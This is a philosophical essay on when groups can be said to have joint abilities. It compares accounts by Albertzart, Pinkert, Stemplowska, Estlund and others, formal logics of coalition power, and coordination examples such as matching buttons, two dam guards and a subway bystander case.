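Albertzart offers an alternative to the view that joint abilities belong to a plurality. She accepts that defenders of that view can say a joint ability belongs to several agents at once, and needn't assign it to one strange thing that isn't an agent. But she thinks this doesn't explain who chooses whether to use the ability. If the agents choose jointly, she objects, their choice is itself a joint action, which they can perform only if they already have a joint ability.

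On her account, "Joint ability is a relation in which two or more agents stand." If Paul and Quentin can lift a piano together, Paul has the ability to lift it with Quentin, and Quentin has the ability to lift it with Paul. Each of these abilities belongs to one person, but it is an ability to perform a joint action. Nat may be able to operate on Oscar, but that isn't a joint ability, because Oscar does nothing. Miller (2019), in *Joint Abilities, Joint Know-how and Collective Knowledge*, also says that joint abilities belong to individual agents, but adds that the agents possess them jointly.

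Albertzart distinguishes two abilities that each partner has. Hanno, a ballet dancer, can dance a pas de deux with dancers of a suitable height and weight. He has this general ability even if no such dancer is nearby, just as a key can fit locks of a certain shape even if no door has one. He also has the specific ability to dance with Jane. This ability is conditional on Jane being able and willing to dance with him, so he loses it if she breaks her leg.

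The main advantage of this account is that it explains how agents can be in control. Hanno doesn't control Jane, but once she is able and willing to dance, it is up to him whether they dance. It also discourages vague claims about what "we" can do, since it requires specifying who is able to do what with whom.

But this account seems to let people become unable to do something just by being unwilling to do it. Suppose Paul and Quentin are both strong enough to help lift the piano, but both refuse. Since neither has a willing partner, neither has the specific ability to lift it with the other. So they seem unable to lift it together, although they could do so as soon as they both changed their minds. Likewise, if all five bystanders in Held's subway car were determined to stay in their seats, none had the specific ability to help restrain the attacker. Albertzart can say that they kept their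 general abilities, but Collins's account seems better here because it avoids this consequence.

Albertzart's account also excludes any outcome that people produce without acting jointly. For example, in a case that Lawford-Smith introduced and Schwenkenbecher took up, a cattle farm will go out of business if too few of its regular customers place orders. One month, some customers happen to fall ill, some are travelling and others receive food as a gift, and the farm has to close. This doesn't show that the customers were able to close it, since people can succeed by a fluke. But Schwenkenbecher, as Albertzart reports, replies that it doesn't show they were unable to, either. On Schwenkenbecher's view, their ability depends on whether they could in principle have combined their actions on purpose.

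Schwenkenbecher seems right about this. Each customer could have decided not to order, and if enough of them had, the farm would have closed whether or not anyone was ill. So the customers were able to close it by Collins's definition, and also by Schwenkenbecher's if they could have conceived of a boycott. They probably weren't able to on Albertzart's account, because customers who don't know about each other can't act jointly, so somebody would first have to organise the boycott.

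More troublingly, the account may also exclude things that very many people achieve by acting separately. If enough people get vaccinated against certain infectious diseases, they protect those who are too young, old or ill for the vaccine. Schwenkenbecher says that this may take about 90 per cent of the population, depending on the disease. Most people who go to a clinic don't know who else is going, so it's doubtful that they are acting jointly. If they aren't, Albertzart has to say that they have a potentiality to protect the vulnerable but no joint ability. That is consistent, and she can add that states and individuals still have abilities and duties of their own. But suppose a health minister says that "we can protect these people", and we want to know whether vaccination would work if enough of us took part. Collins's definition is the right one for that question, and for many diseases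 the answer is yes. Albertzart's is more useful when we want to know whom the minister could call on to act together.

Sometimes very little is needed to turn a potentiality into a joint ability. Schwenkenbecher imagines two people who live on opposite shores of a lake. Each can keep her own sewage out of the water, but neither can keep the lake clean by herself. The local council writes to both, asking them to let no dirty water into the lake and telling them that every neighbour has had the same instructions. Schwenkenbecher says that they can now keep the lake clean without acting together in the strict sense. Albertzart might even call it a joint action, since they now share a goal and each has some reason to think that the other will do her part. Each neighbour could already keep her own sewage out of the water, and the letters told her what to do and that she wasn't the only one being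 careful.

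## Checking that members know which parts to play

Priya and Tom are in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each room has a ring of ten identical buttons, and each button has a partner in the other room. A safe opens if Priya and Tom press partnered buttons at noon. They both know all this, and they get one try. If they choose at random, they have a one in ten chance of success, because only one of Tom's ten buttons is the partner of the button Priya presses.

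Now suppose somebody paints one button and its partner red, and tells both people. They may well succeed, since each can expect the other to notice the red button and press it, but success still isn't certain. If each presses the red button nine times out of ten and otherwise picks another at random, the safe opens about 81 per cent of the time.

It is unclear whether Priya and Tom could have opened the safe without the paint, which gave them no new physical power. Each could press any button, and the safe would have opened if their choices had matched. Collins's definition supports the view that they could have opened it, since both were able to do their parts in a pattern that would reliably open the safe. But neither had any way of telling which pattern to follow, which is a reason to think they couldn't. Perhaps they had the general ability to open the safe but not the specific ability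 to open it that day.

### What a group can force

Logicians have a precise definition of what a group can do. Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, introduces coalition logic, a formal language for reasoning about the power of groups. A group can bring about an outcome, in this sense, if its members have a joint strategy that secures the outcome whatever everybody else does. For a single round of choices, we can write this as:

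∃a ∀b: outcome(a, b) ∈ X

Here a is a combination of actions by the group's members, b is a combination of actions by everyone outside the group, and X is the set of outcomes that count as success. The formula means that some a leads to success whatever b is.

Suppose a saboteur can disconnect any one pair of buttons at the moment Priya and Tom press theirs. Whichever pair the saboteur disconnects, some other pair would open the safe, but no single pair would open it in every case. Coalition logic requires a single pair that works whatever the saboteur does, so in its sense Priya and Tom can't open the safe. Pauly calls this condition α-effectivity, and the weaker one, which lets the pair depend on what the saboteur does, β-effectivity.

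Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, apply the same idea to processes with many steps, such as those in a computer system. Their logic can express the claim that some of the players can make something happen eventually, or keep something true forever, whatever the other players do. For example, a processor may be able to get access to a shared memory if all the processors cooperate ("collaborative possibility") or no matter what the others do ("adversarial possibility"). Claims about what "we can" do are often ambiguous in the same way, as with the two governments that could rid the world of a nerve agent only if no third government made any.

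In both logics, a group is able to do something if some combination of its members' actions would achieve it whatever outsiders do, even if the members have no way to coordinate on that combination. In the original case there is no saboteur, and the safe opens if Priya and Tom press any button and its partner. Coalition logic therefore counts them as able to open it, even without red paint. It would still count them as able if there were a thousand identical buttons, although they would succeed only one time in a thousand if they chose at random.

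Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, traces this result to an unstated assumption that the members of a group can communicate and agree on a plan. If a telephone line connected the rooms, it would be correct to say that Priya and Tom can open the safe. We can therefore use the definition to find out what a group could do if its members could first agree on a plan. This would help us decide whether to install a telephone, but we still wouldn't know what Priya and Tom can do without one.

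### Missing facts and missing agreement

An obvious repair is to require that the members know a strategy that works. This could mean knowing that some strategy works, or knowing which particular strategy does. Someone with a bunch of keys may know that one of them opens the door without knowing which, and so have only the first kind of knowledge. Jamroga and Ågotnes call the second, more useful kind "practical" or "constructive". In *Constructive Knowledge*, they add a way of expressing it to a version of alternating-time temporal logic for players who lack some of the facts.

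Suppose that only one of the ten pairs of buttons is live and that neither Priya nor Tom knows which. They know that some joint strategy works, but not which one. A telephone would help only a little. If they can agree on a pair, they have a one in ten chance of picking the live one, compared with one in a hundred if each chooses alone. They need someone who knows the wiring. Hawke describes two generals in a similar position. They can communicate with perfect reliability, but they can win only if they attack when the enemy changes the guard, and neither knows when that is.

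In the original puzzle, though, Priya and Tom already have constructive knowledge. For each of the ten pairs of buttons, they know that pressing that pair would open the safe. That gives them ten strategies that work, but they fail if each follows a different one. The only thing each doesn't know is which one the other will choose. So they count as able to open the safe even if we require constructive knowledge. Hawke notes that work on logics of ability and knowledge has dealt mostly with players who are unsure about the state of the game, and less with coordination.

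Someone who wants to help a group should find out which kind of knowledge it lacks. If villagers don't know which of their ten wells is clean, they need a water test. If they know that all ten are clean but have to meet at the same one, they need an announcement saying which one.

### When every remaining combination works

In 2007, Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, proposed a definition that takes coordination into account. It works by elimination:

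1. Each member starts with every strategy open to her.
2. She discards a strategy if she believes that another would work whenever it does, and might also work when it doesn't.
3. The members repeat this, ignoring any strategies they believe the others have discarded, until nobody has anything left to discard.
4. The team is jointly able to reach its goal if every combination of the remaining strategies would reach it.

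Suppose only one pair of buttons is live, and Priya and Tom both know which. Pressing a dead button never works, so each discards nine buttons. The one remaining combination opens the safe, so they are able to open it. If all ten pairs are live, each button works only if the other person presses its partner. No button is better than any other, so neither person discards any. Only ten of the 100 possible combinations work, so Priya and Tom are not able to open the safe.

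A member who has a strategy that would always work must also know that it would. Suppose one of Tom's buttons would open the safe whatever Priya pressed, but he doesn't know this. In coalition logic, he can still open the safe by himself, but under Ghaderi and colleagues' definition, he and Priya can't open it even together.

More surprisingly, the definition also implies that a team may be able to reach a demanding goal but not an easier one. To make one of the paper's examples concrete, suppose Pat and Quinn keep two lighthouses within sight of each other. Pat acts first and knows whether the tide is high. Quinn doesn't, but she knows that Pat knows. At high tide only Pat's lamp should be lit, and at low tide only Quinn's. They can do this because Quinn can look at Pat's lamp and do the opposite. Now suppose it no longer matters what Pat does, but Quinn should still light her lamp only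 at low tide. This goal is easier to satisfy, but they can't reach it, because Pat could signal high tide by either lighting his lamp or leaving it unlit, and Quinn can't tell which code he is using.

Similarly, Priya and Tom can both press the red button if that is their goal, since each knows what to do. But if their goal is only to make their choices match, this definition implies that they can't, even though both pressing red would achieve it. This is a good reason to give people specific instructions. Organisers who ask everyone to meet at the town hall at six may succeed where those who ask everyone to meet "somewhere in town" would fail.

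Hawke reaches similar results for two people with a simpler test. They can succeed without communicating if one of them has an action that would secure the goal as long as the other avoids actions that make success impossible. He also shows that being able to do each of two things doesn't imply being able to do both. For example, two housemates who can't reach each other can make sure there is milk in the fridge, since each can buy a carton. They can also make sure they don't end up with two cartons, since each can refrain from buying one. But they can't make sure they get exactly one.

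On both accounts, the red paint doesn't affect whether Priya and Tom are able to open the safe. The colour of a button doesn't change which combinations work, and Ghaderi and colleagues assume in their examples that the members have no existing conventions favouring one strategy over another. Hawke deliberately leaves out the psychological devices, such as a shared focus on one option, that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. He is interested in the ability to guarantee an outcome, and an 81 per cent chance isn't a guarantee. But the paint matters to most people who ask whether a group can do something, because they would settle for less than a guarantee.

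### One pattern that stands out

The paint does matter under Felix Pinkert's 2014 definition of joint ability, which Albertzart quotes in full. Several people are immediately able to do something together if there is "exactly one salient collective pattern of actions" that amounts to doing it, and each relevant member believes she needs to do her part in the pattern for the group to succeed. A salient pattern is one that stands out.

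Priya and Tom aren't able to open the safe with ten identical buttons, because no pattern stands out. They are able to open it if one pair is red, provided that each believes she or he needs to press red. If two pairs are red, they aren't able to, because two patterns stand out and they would have only an even chance of success even if both were sure to press a red button. They also aren't able to open it if only Priya's room has red paint. She may notice the red button, but she has no reason to think that Tom will press its partner.

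These verdicts are close to what most of us would probably say, though the belief needs careful interpretation. Priya needs to press red only if Tom is going to, since the safe would also open if they chose another matching pair.

Pinkert also allows a group to become able in steps. Members who are not immediately able to reach their goal may be immediately able to do something that would make them able to reach it. The relevant members must believe that this first step would have that effect, and that they will take it if they are going to reach the goal. There can be any number of steps. Suppose that Priya's telephone can only make calls and Tom's can only receive them. They don't yet know which buttons to press, but it is obvious that Priya should ring and Tom should answer, and they can then choose a button. If both telephones could make calls, the first step might be a coordination problem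 too, since if they rang each other at the same moment, both would find the line engaged.

This extension is important for larger groups. The residents of a town about to flood may not know who should fill sandbags and who should carry them. But if they all know that the fire chief will hand out jobs at the station, they only need to know that they should go there. Wringe doubts that this helps with obligations that would fall on humanity as a whole. There may be a path to ending world hunger, but the people who would have to take the first step may not be able to identify it. According to Wringe, Pinkert is more optimistic and thinks that members have the necessary beliefs for many global obligations.

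### Is one pattern too few?

Collins objects that many patterns of action may produce an outcome, and that several of them may stand out. The mob at the Capitol, for example, could have got in by many combinations of pushing and climbing. Collins thinks this variety is a reason to ascribe an ability to a group, so she finds it strange that under Pinkert's definition it is a reason not to.

She is right that "exactly one" is too strict. Several patterns are a problem only if they clash. The passers-by who lifted the burning car could have gripped it in many places, and it didn't much matter who stood where. But Priya and Tom fail if they follow different patterns. Ghaderi and colleagues' test handles this better because it depends on whether the remaining combinations work, not on how many there are.

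A sensible compromise is to apply their test only to the parts that people are reasonably likely to choose, given what they notice and what they know about one another. With ten identical buttons, every choice is equally likely and most combinations fail. With one red pair, most of the likely choices are red and the safe usually opens. The passers-by also meet the test, because almost any sensible combination of grips will lift the car. This version also lets ability come in degrees, as Schwenkenbecher thinks it should. Two red pairs give Priya and Tom only an even chance of opening the safe, but that is a better chance than they have with no red pairs.

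### Do members need to believe anything?

Collins also rejects the requirement that members have beliefs about their parts, and reports that Schwenkenbecher has similar worries. Collins's examples of milk prices and an uninhabitable Earth show that a group can produce some outcomes without its members knowing their parts, but people bring these outcomes about by doing what they would do anyway. We needn't check whether members know their parts for claims about such outcomes, but we should for opening the safe and for any other plan that requires people to change what they do in ways that fit together.

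Wringe's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns people who are trying to achieve something. He imagines a group of rescuers who save a whole crew from drowning. At each stage they can see only how to rescue the next person, and at the start none of them believes that they can save everyone. They would also have succeeded if circumstances had been slightly different, so their success wasn't a fluke. Wringe concludes that they were able to save the whole crew all along, and he thinks the same is true if they merely hope that their efforts will succeed. Pinkert's step-by-step ability doesn't cover these rescuers, because they lack the beliefs it requires.

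Wringe adds that we don't usually accept "it didn't occur to me" as an excuse. He imagines he has promised to bring his son a birthday present from a trip abroad. Through laziness or disorganisation, he doesn't notice he has a free half-day before travelling home, and he returns without a present. He could have bought one, and he should have thought of it. Wringe sees no good reason to be more lenient with groups, since we can expect people to look out for joint projects they could contribute to.

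This is convincing up to a point, but Priya and Tom's case is different. Wringe could have glanced at his diary and seen that he had time to go shopping, whereas Priya and Tom can't work out which of ten identical buttons to press, however long they think. So we should ask what the members of a group could find out or work out in time, not only what they believe now.

Wringe's other argument is about demoralisation. If ought implies can, and a group can't do something unless its members have certain beliefs, then anyone can reduce the group's obligations by persuading its members that nothing will work. Suppose there is a plan that would end world hunger but require sacrifices from all of us. Wringe finds it implausible that he could escape his share just by convincing everyone that the plan is hopeless.

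The idea that one person can reduce what a group is able to do isn't always strange. If Tom scraped the paint off both red buttons before Priya came in, he and Priya would be less able to open the safe, and we could blame him for that. But if he only persuades her that the safe is jammed, the red buttons still work, and she could find this out by pressing hers. It seems better to say that he has discouraged her from using an ability than that she has lost it.

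### Finding one's part along the way

The rescuers don't need a complete plan because they can see how each rescue goes before they start the next. But Priya and Tom get only one try. Suppose instead that they still have no telephone or paint, but can try as often as they like, and a light beside each button shows whether the other person has just pressed the matching button.

If their first choices don't match and each then copies the other, they swap buttons and fail again, and they might go on swapping for ever. If both stay with their first choices, they also keep failing. They succeed as soon as one stays and the other follows. Even if each tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or follow, they have a 50% chance of succeeding on every further try, and the chance that they still haven't succeeded after ten more tries is less than one in a thousand.

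In *Joint know-how*, Birch (2018) describes the skills involved in this kind of coordination. His main example is two brothers, John and Barney Biglin, rowing a boat with one oar each. Each needs to know how to row in his own seat, though not in the other's. Because the boat will veer about if they row at different rates, each must also be able to predict and monitor what the other is doing, and to adjust his own stroke before things go wrong.

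Birch adds that each person must be easy to follow, which Priya and Tom are not when they keep swapping buttons. He cites a study of skilled individual rowers learning to row in pairs. The rower in the stern learned to take slower, longer strokes at a steadier rate, which made it easier for the other to keep time. Similarly, pianists who can't hear the piano may stay together by exaggerating their head and finger movements.

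This kind of know-how doesn't depend on correct beliefs about one's partner. Birch says that John and Barney would still know how to row together even if John secretly and wrongly thought Barney was incompetent. That fits well with Wringe's criticism of Pinkert.

But people can succeed together without joint know-how in Birch's sense. Two people can paint a house by doing different rooms on different days, and two singers can record their halves of a duet in separate studios. They need an agreed plan or a score, and then each can rely on individual skill. The red paint serves a similar purpose for Priya and Tom. So not every group needs mutual monitoring, but it gives people another way to find their parts when they don't know them in advance, if they have enough time and can see what the others are doing.

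Birch restricts his account to pairs. Millions of people can't watch one another as two rowers do, but sometimes they don't have to. In Wringe's case of the sinking boat, every swimmer can see that jumping out will help, and it does no harm if more jump than necessary. Vaccination against an infectious disease is similar. It is harder for members to know which parts to play when too many contributions are as bad as too few, as with the housemates who want exactly one carton of milk.

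In a large group, members can sometimes rely on a published total instead of watching each other. During a drought, the households of a city can't see how much water the others use, but the water company can announce each day how much the city has used and how much it can safely use. If the figure is too high, people know to cut back further. Households can't work out from the total exactly how much to save, so the city may miss its target for the first few days, but people can then adjust. If they had only one day to get it right, they would need to know their shares in advance.

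## Checking whether the group would succeed if it tried

*Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood 2007) gives the example of a father who could easily go to his daughter's hockey game on Saturday, but is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper. Going is perfectly feasible for him, but very unlikely. Similarly, the members of a group may be able to do parts that combine, and may know which parts to play, but still not act. The chance that a group will succeed is therefore a poor guide to what it can do, and we need to know how likely it would be to succeed if it tried.

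### Likely to succeed, given trying

According to the conditional account of ability, someone is able to do something if she would be likely to succeed if she tried. Brennan and Southwood give an account of this kind for feasibility, which is how they understand the "can" in "ought implies can". They argue that mere logical possibility is too weak, because it is logically possible for someone with no medical training to successfully perform delicate brain surgery. Likelihood is too strict, because a lazy father may be unlikely to do something he is able to do. They settle on "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying".

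If someone can't do a thing without trying, the chance that she does it is the chance that she tries multiplied by the chance that she succeeds if she tries. Suppose the father has a 2 per cent chance of trying to get to the game and a 95 per cent chance of getting there if he tries. The chance that he gets there is 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9 per cent. Suppose also that an overconfident amateur is certain to attempt the brain operation and has a 1.9 per cent chance of success. The two outcomes are equally unlikely, but only getting to the game is feasible, because the father would very probably succeed if he tried.

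Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith proposed a similar account in 2012, which Stemplowska (2016) quotes and criticises in *Feasibility*. They use a yes-or-no test and a test of degree. An action fails the yes-or-no test if it conflicts with a hard constraint, which nobody could overcome. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, borrows an example from Gilabert: no government can provide every citizen with more than the average national income, because incomes can't all be above their own average. Soft constraints, such as economic and cultural conditions, can change. By the test of degree, one outcome is more feasible than another if an attempt to bring it about would be more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints.

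The two accounts differ about attempts that are unlikely to succeed. As Stemplowska reads them, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith would call the amateur's operation feasible, though only slightly, because it is possible. Brennan and Southwood don't count it as feasible at all. Stemplowska sides with them and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the chance of success must be at least 50 per cent. This seems the better choice for "we can" claims, because hardly any of them would be false if a one in a million chance were enough.

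Brennan and Southwood designed their account for agents, which they take to include governments, companies and the Rotary Club. They also warn that what "we" refers to can change in the middle of an argument. Someone who says "we ought to do this" may really be addressing the management, or a few people who couldn't do it by themselves. The agent who has the obligation must be the one for whom the action is feasible.

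### When trying is the difficulty

Philosophers have long known that the conditional account goes wrong when someone can't try. Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, discuss two well-known examples. Keith Lehrer imagines having a pathological aversion to small red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, and being offered a bowl of sweets that includes some. He would take one if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to. In Susan Wolf's example, a woman attacked on a dark street would have screamed if she had chosen to, but is too paralysed by fear even to consider it. The conditional account implies that both are able to act, which seems wrong.

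Kadri Vihvelin replies that the woman is able to scream, since she knows how to and doesn't have laryngitis, but that she can't bring herself to do it. Southwood and Gilabert answer that this depends on what "bring herself to" means. If it means acting on a choice reached by deliberating, Vihvelin may be right, because people can scream without deliberating. But then the conditional account has to be about deliberate choices too, and it gets other cases wrong. Suppose a friend throws a cricket ball at you as a prank when you walk through her front door. You may be able to catch it, but stopping to deliberate would take away that ability, because the ball would hit the vase behind you before you had decided.

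Suppose instead that "bringing herself to scream" only requires the minimal kind of choice that is part of every action. Then someone who can't make that choice has no way of screaming, so it's hard to see how she could be able to scream. Southwood and Gilabert conclude that anyone who wants to keep the conditional account needs a different solution. Kearl and Wallace are more pessimistic, arguing that the best recent versions of the account still face counterexamples and presuppose the ability to perform basic actions, such as raising an arm.

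That is a serious problem for a theory of what ability is, but a smaller one for judging "we can" claims. We can usually assume that people are able to stand up, sign a letter or turn a key. We then need to know what they would achieve if they all did so, and the conditional account is well suited to that.

Trying can also stop a group from succeeding. An audience may be able to leave a theatre in three minutes, but if everybody tries to get out as fast as possible, they jam the doors and it takes ten. They can still leave in three minutes if each person tries to walk out in turn. So when we ask what would happen if a group tried, we have to say what each member would be trying to do.

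### What it would be for a group to try

Lawford-Smith thinks there is no good way to say what it would be for an uncoordinated group to try, so she finds the test "nonsensical" for university students. A single student who tries to get to a protest intends to go and sets off, and a company's board can adopt a plan and assign tasks. University students as such have no shared intention and no board. If she is right, "university students can stop the fee rise" is ill-formed.

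Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, answer that several people can try to do something together if each tries to do her part. Stemplowska takes a similar approach, though she rejects the conditional account. We can ask what would happen if the first person tried, and the second, and so on up to the three billionth, instead of asking what would happen if a group of three billion tried.

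Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, goes further and argues that the group itself can try. In an example he takes from Collins, the people on a beach can rescue a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. Suppose each of them intends to help if the others will, and they talk frantically about how to do it but don't find a way in time. It seems right to say that they tried to save the swimmer. Aas thinks the people on the beach must have tried together, because each knew that nobody could save her alone and so tried only to help. Someone who encourages a friend to train for a race is likewise trying to help her win it, but he isn't trying to win it himself. Aas admits that the argument is only presumptive, since we might be confused when we talk like this, but he sees no reason to think that we are.

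We can accept the reply without settling whether the group tries or only its members do. The conditional account requires only that we know what to imagine when we ask what would happen if they tried, and we know that in either case.

The claim that a group could succeed if all its members were willing is riskier than the claim that it could succeed if they all did their parts. The people on the beach would save the swimmer if they all took their places in the chain, but if each was only ready to do so once the others had, they might all stand there waiting. Aas notes this problem, which he credits to Robert Goodin, and suggests that people may need a more complicated kind of willingness. He adds that people who are all ready may still fail to act together, for example because they share no language.

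Lawford-Smith's objection still has some force when nobody can say what part each person would play. Students who want to protest can turn up at the town hall. But if someone says that humanity could solve climate change if it tried, it isn't clear whether we should imagine people flying less, voting differently or building nuclear power stations. Blomberg and Petersson are themselves somewhat sceptical about extending accounts of small emergencies to problems like this one, where people can't identify the others they would have to work with and it isn't obvious what needs doing. It seems best to call such a claim incomplete. Once the speaker describes a pattern of actions, we can ask what would happen if people tried to follow it, and the claim is then true or false.

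Lawford-Smith also considers a test that doesn't mention trying. A group passes if it would do the thing in most situations very similar to the actual one. This excludes flukes, as Collins's robustness requirement does, but it brings back the problem of the lazy father, who would stay in bed in nearly every similar situation. The test works well for judging whether we can rely on a group to act, but not whether the group is able to.

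### Cannot and will not

Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, defends a version of the conditional account and sharply distinguishes what people are unable to do from what they won't do. Stemplowska describes one of his favourite examples, a lecturer whom nobody could induce to dance like a chicken in front of her students. She almost certainly won't do it, but she obviously can. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could "do no other", and Estlund comments that either Luther didn't mean he was unable to act differently, or what he said wasn't true.

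Estlund mainly argues against the idea that justice can't ask people to be less selfish than they are. He replies that when we say people "can't bring themselves" to be as generous or impartial as a theory of justice demands, we describe how strongly they are disposed against it but don't show that they are unable to do it. He allows exceptions such as phobias and addictions, but doesn't think they ruin the account, just as a compass is still a device that points north even though it goes wrong near certain metal objects.

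This distinction helps us judge excuses. "We can't end poverty, because people are too selfish" gives a reason to think that people won't end poverty, not that they can't. The passengers in Held's subway car might say that they couldn't have stopped the killing because nobody would have joined in. As with the German army, this is a much better excuse for a member who was ready to act than for the whole group.

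The difference between "can't" and "won't" is sometimes hard to see from outside. A passenger who stays in his seat may be indifferent, or he may be as paralysed as the woman in Wolf's example. Stemplowska offers a way to tell the two apart.

### Know-how and incentives

Stemplowska suggests that a person is unwilling, rather than unable, to do something if some conceivable incentive would get her to do it. The incentive needn't be one that anybody could really offer, and Stemplowska mentions immortality and eternal beauty. Suppose a woman can't bring herself to approach a spider, but would if her child's happiness were at stake. On this view, she was able to approach it all along and just didn't think it was worth it. But someone who has gone without sleep for long enough will fall asleep whatever she is promised, so she is unable to stay awake.

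Stemplowska distinguishes difficulty from cost, following G. A. Cohen. Cycling from Oxford to Heathrow with a friend on the bicycle is difficult, but not costly if she likes the friend. Kissing a frog is easy, but costly because it is disgusting. On her view, only difficulty affects feasibility. She adds a clause for people who refuse every incentive because they think an action is wrong. She hopes no incentive could make her readers commit murder, but that doesn't mean they are unable to do it.

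Incentives aren't enough, because people also need to know what to do. Someone who could escape from a cell by pressing a certain stone, but has no idea of this, can't escape. If we offered her a million pounds to press that stone, she would get out, but only because our offer told her how. So Stemplowska excludes offers that contain the relevant knowledge. On what she calls the constrained account, something is feasible for several people if there is a set of incentives, one for each of them, such that:

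- given the incentives, they are likely to try to do their parts;
- given the incentives, they are likely to succeed in doing them;
- the offers don't themselves tell them how to achieve the result, or that their own parts are needed.

The last condition is meant to exclude some collective actions that would be easy if everyone tried, such as the mass nose-touching that Collins counts among humanity's abilities. Stemplowska objects that the conditional account makes it more feasible for three billion people to touch their noses next Tuesday than for a football team to carry out a plan for scoring a goal, since the footballers might fail even if they tried. She thinks the conditional account would also lead us to choose the wrong policies. We might try to secure world peace by having everyone treat each other kindly, when we should be reforming the UN's peacekeeping force. The nose-touching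 isn't feasible on her own account, because there aren't three billion people who could know by Tuesday that they were supposed to take part.

Stemplowska's example isn't quite as damaging to the conditional account as she suggests. Suppose each person who tries to touch her nose has a one in a million chance of failing, perhaps because she forgets the day, independently of the others. Three people would almost certainly all succeed. But among three billion we should expect about 3,000 failures, and the chance of none is practically zero. To have even a 50 per cent chance that everybody succeeds, each person's chance of failing would have to be below about one in four billion. So a defender of the conditional account can agree, without mentioning knowledge, that three billion people can't all do it. Stemplowska's argument works better if we ask for only 99 per cent of them. They would easily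 manage that if they all tried, but most of them would still have no way to hear of the plan in time.

Some large-scale aims pass her test. She thinks ending child prostitution may be feasible, although extremely unlikely given what some people want. Everyone involved may be able to know what they themselves have to do, even if a police officer doesn't know exactly what her colleagues will say to a suspect.

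Her account is less convincing about Estlund's case of two doctors. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and the other, Patch, stitches up the wound. Surgery without stitches would only make the death agonising. Each is going to play golf whether or not the other turns up. Stemplowska assumes that they can't communicate and that each has good reason to expect the other to stay away. She concludes that it isn't feasible for them to save the patient. She compares them with two people in separate rooms who have to press the same button out of 1,000 numbered ones, which is a larger version of Priya and Tom's puzzle.

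Estlund agrees that the people with the buttons are unable to succeed, although he adds in a footnote that they would quite likely both press number 1. But he says the doctors are different because each knows exactly what to do. A pianist who knows that her duet partner won't turn up still knows how to play her part. He also argues that the doctors don't need to expect success to save the patient intentionally. In American football, a quarterback may throw the ball with only a slim hope that his team-mate will catch it. If the team-mate does, nobody would say that they scored by accident.

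Estlund seems right about this. If somebody secretly paid each doctor enough to come to the hospital and do her part, they would save the patient without having to learn anything more about surgery. Each doctor lacks only a reason to expect the other to come, and only because the other would rather play golf. If this made the operation infeasible, unwillingness would count as inability. Albertzart's account seems to have this result, which Stemplowska wants to avoid.

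In a later paper, *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), Stemplowska calls Estlund's account too permissive and again ties feasibility to incentives. Estlund replies that a person with no moral objection to dancing like a chicken might still be determined never to do it, whatever anyone offered her. On Stemplowska's account this person would be unable to dance like a chicken, which he finds implausible. He has a point, but few people are so stubborn, so the incentive test is a good practical way to find out whether someone who says "I can't" means "I won't".

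### Two guards with two keys

People who can do something and would like to do it may still not try, because each expects the others not to. For example, Ines and Ruth guard a dam from separate towers and can't communicate. If both turn their keys at noon, the floodgate will open and each will gain 10 points. If only one turns her key, she will set off an alarm and lose 4 points. A guard who doesn't turn her key gets 0.

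If Ines thinks that Ruth will turn her key with probability *p*, the points she can expect from turning her own are:

10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 4

This is more than 0 only if *p* is above 4/14, or 2/7, which is about 29 per cent. The same goes for Ruth.

Suppose each guard thinks there is a one in four chance that the other will turn her key. Then each can expect to lose half a point by turning her own, so neither does, and afterwards each can say that she was right to be pessimistic. If each had thought the chance was one in three, she could have expected to gain about 0.67 points by turning her key, so both would have done so and the gate would have opened. The guards' keys, know-how and wishes are the same in both cases, and only their expectations of each other differ.

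Each guard has a conditional ability to open the gate, because she can open it if the other turns her key. When both are pessimistic, Ines is right to say "I can't open it, because Ruth won't turn her key", and Ruth is right to say the same about Ines. It doesn't follow that they can't open it together, because they would certainly succeed if both tried.

The guards also differ from the lazy father, because both of them want the gate open. Telling them how important floodgates are might not change what they do, but a believable message that the other guard is going to turn her key would be enough. Insurance would also work, because if the dam's owners promised 5 points to anybody who turned her key, each guard would come out ahead even if she were certain that the other would do nothing. So opening the gate passes Stemplowska's incentive test, as it should.

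How much confidence people need depends on what is at stake. If a guard gains *G* when both act and loses *L* when she acts alone, she should act only if *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, she would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other would act. Aas describes a similar case, in which the Emperor Caligula's bodyguards could kill him together but not alone, and spies make it impossible to plan. A failed attempt would have horrible consequences for whoever started it. Each guard suspects that the others are as disgusted with Caligula as he is, but can't be confident that they would join in. So they may all do nothing, although they would succeed if they tried together.

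Caution can leave a group worse off even when nobody risks punishment. Blomberg and Petersson describe a game in which each of two hunters gets 2 if he hunts hare, whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, they get 3 each, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, can expect only 1.5 from hunting stag, so he hunts hare. If both reason like this, they miss the stag. Ines and Ruth's problem is easier. If each thought the other was as likely to turn her key as not, each could expect to gain 3 points by turning her own, and the gate would open.

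### The subway car in numbers

In Held's subway car, at least two of the five bystanders had to act. Suppose each gets up with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50 per cent, there are 32 equally likely combinations of people getting up and staying seated. In one of them nobody gets up, and in five only one person does. The other 26 include at least two people, so the chance that enough of them act is 26/32, or 81 per cent. Here are the results for three probabilities, with the chance that all five act for comparison:

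| Chance that each bystander acts | At least two act | All five act |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 81% | 3% |
| 80% | 99% | 33% |

The five are equally able to stop the attacker in every row, so the middle column doesn't measure their ability. The bystanders in the top row are as strong as those in the bottom row and know just as well what to do. In every row, two people who got up would very probably subdue him. The rows differ only in how willing the bystanders are to act, and therefore in how likely they are to use their ability.

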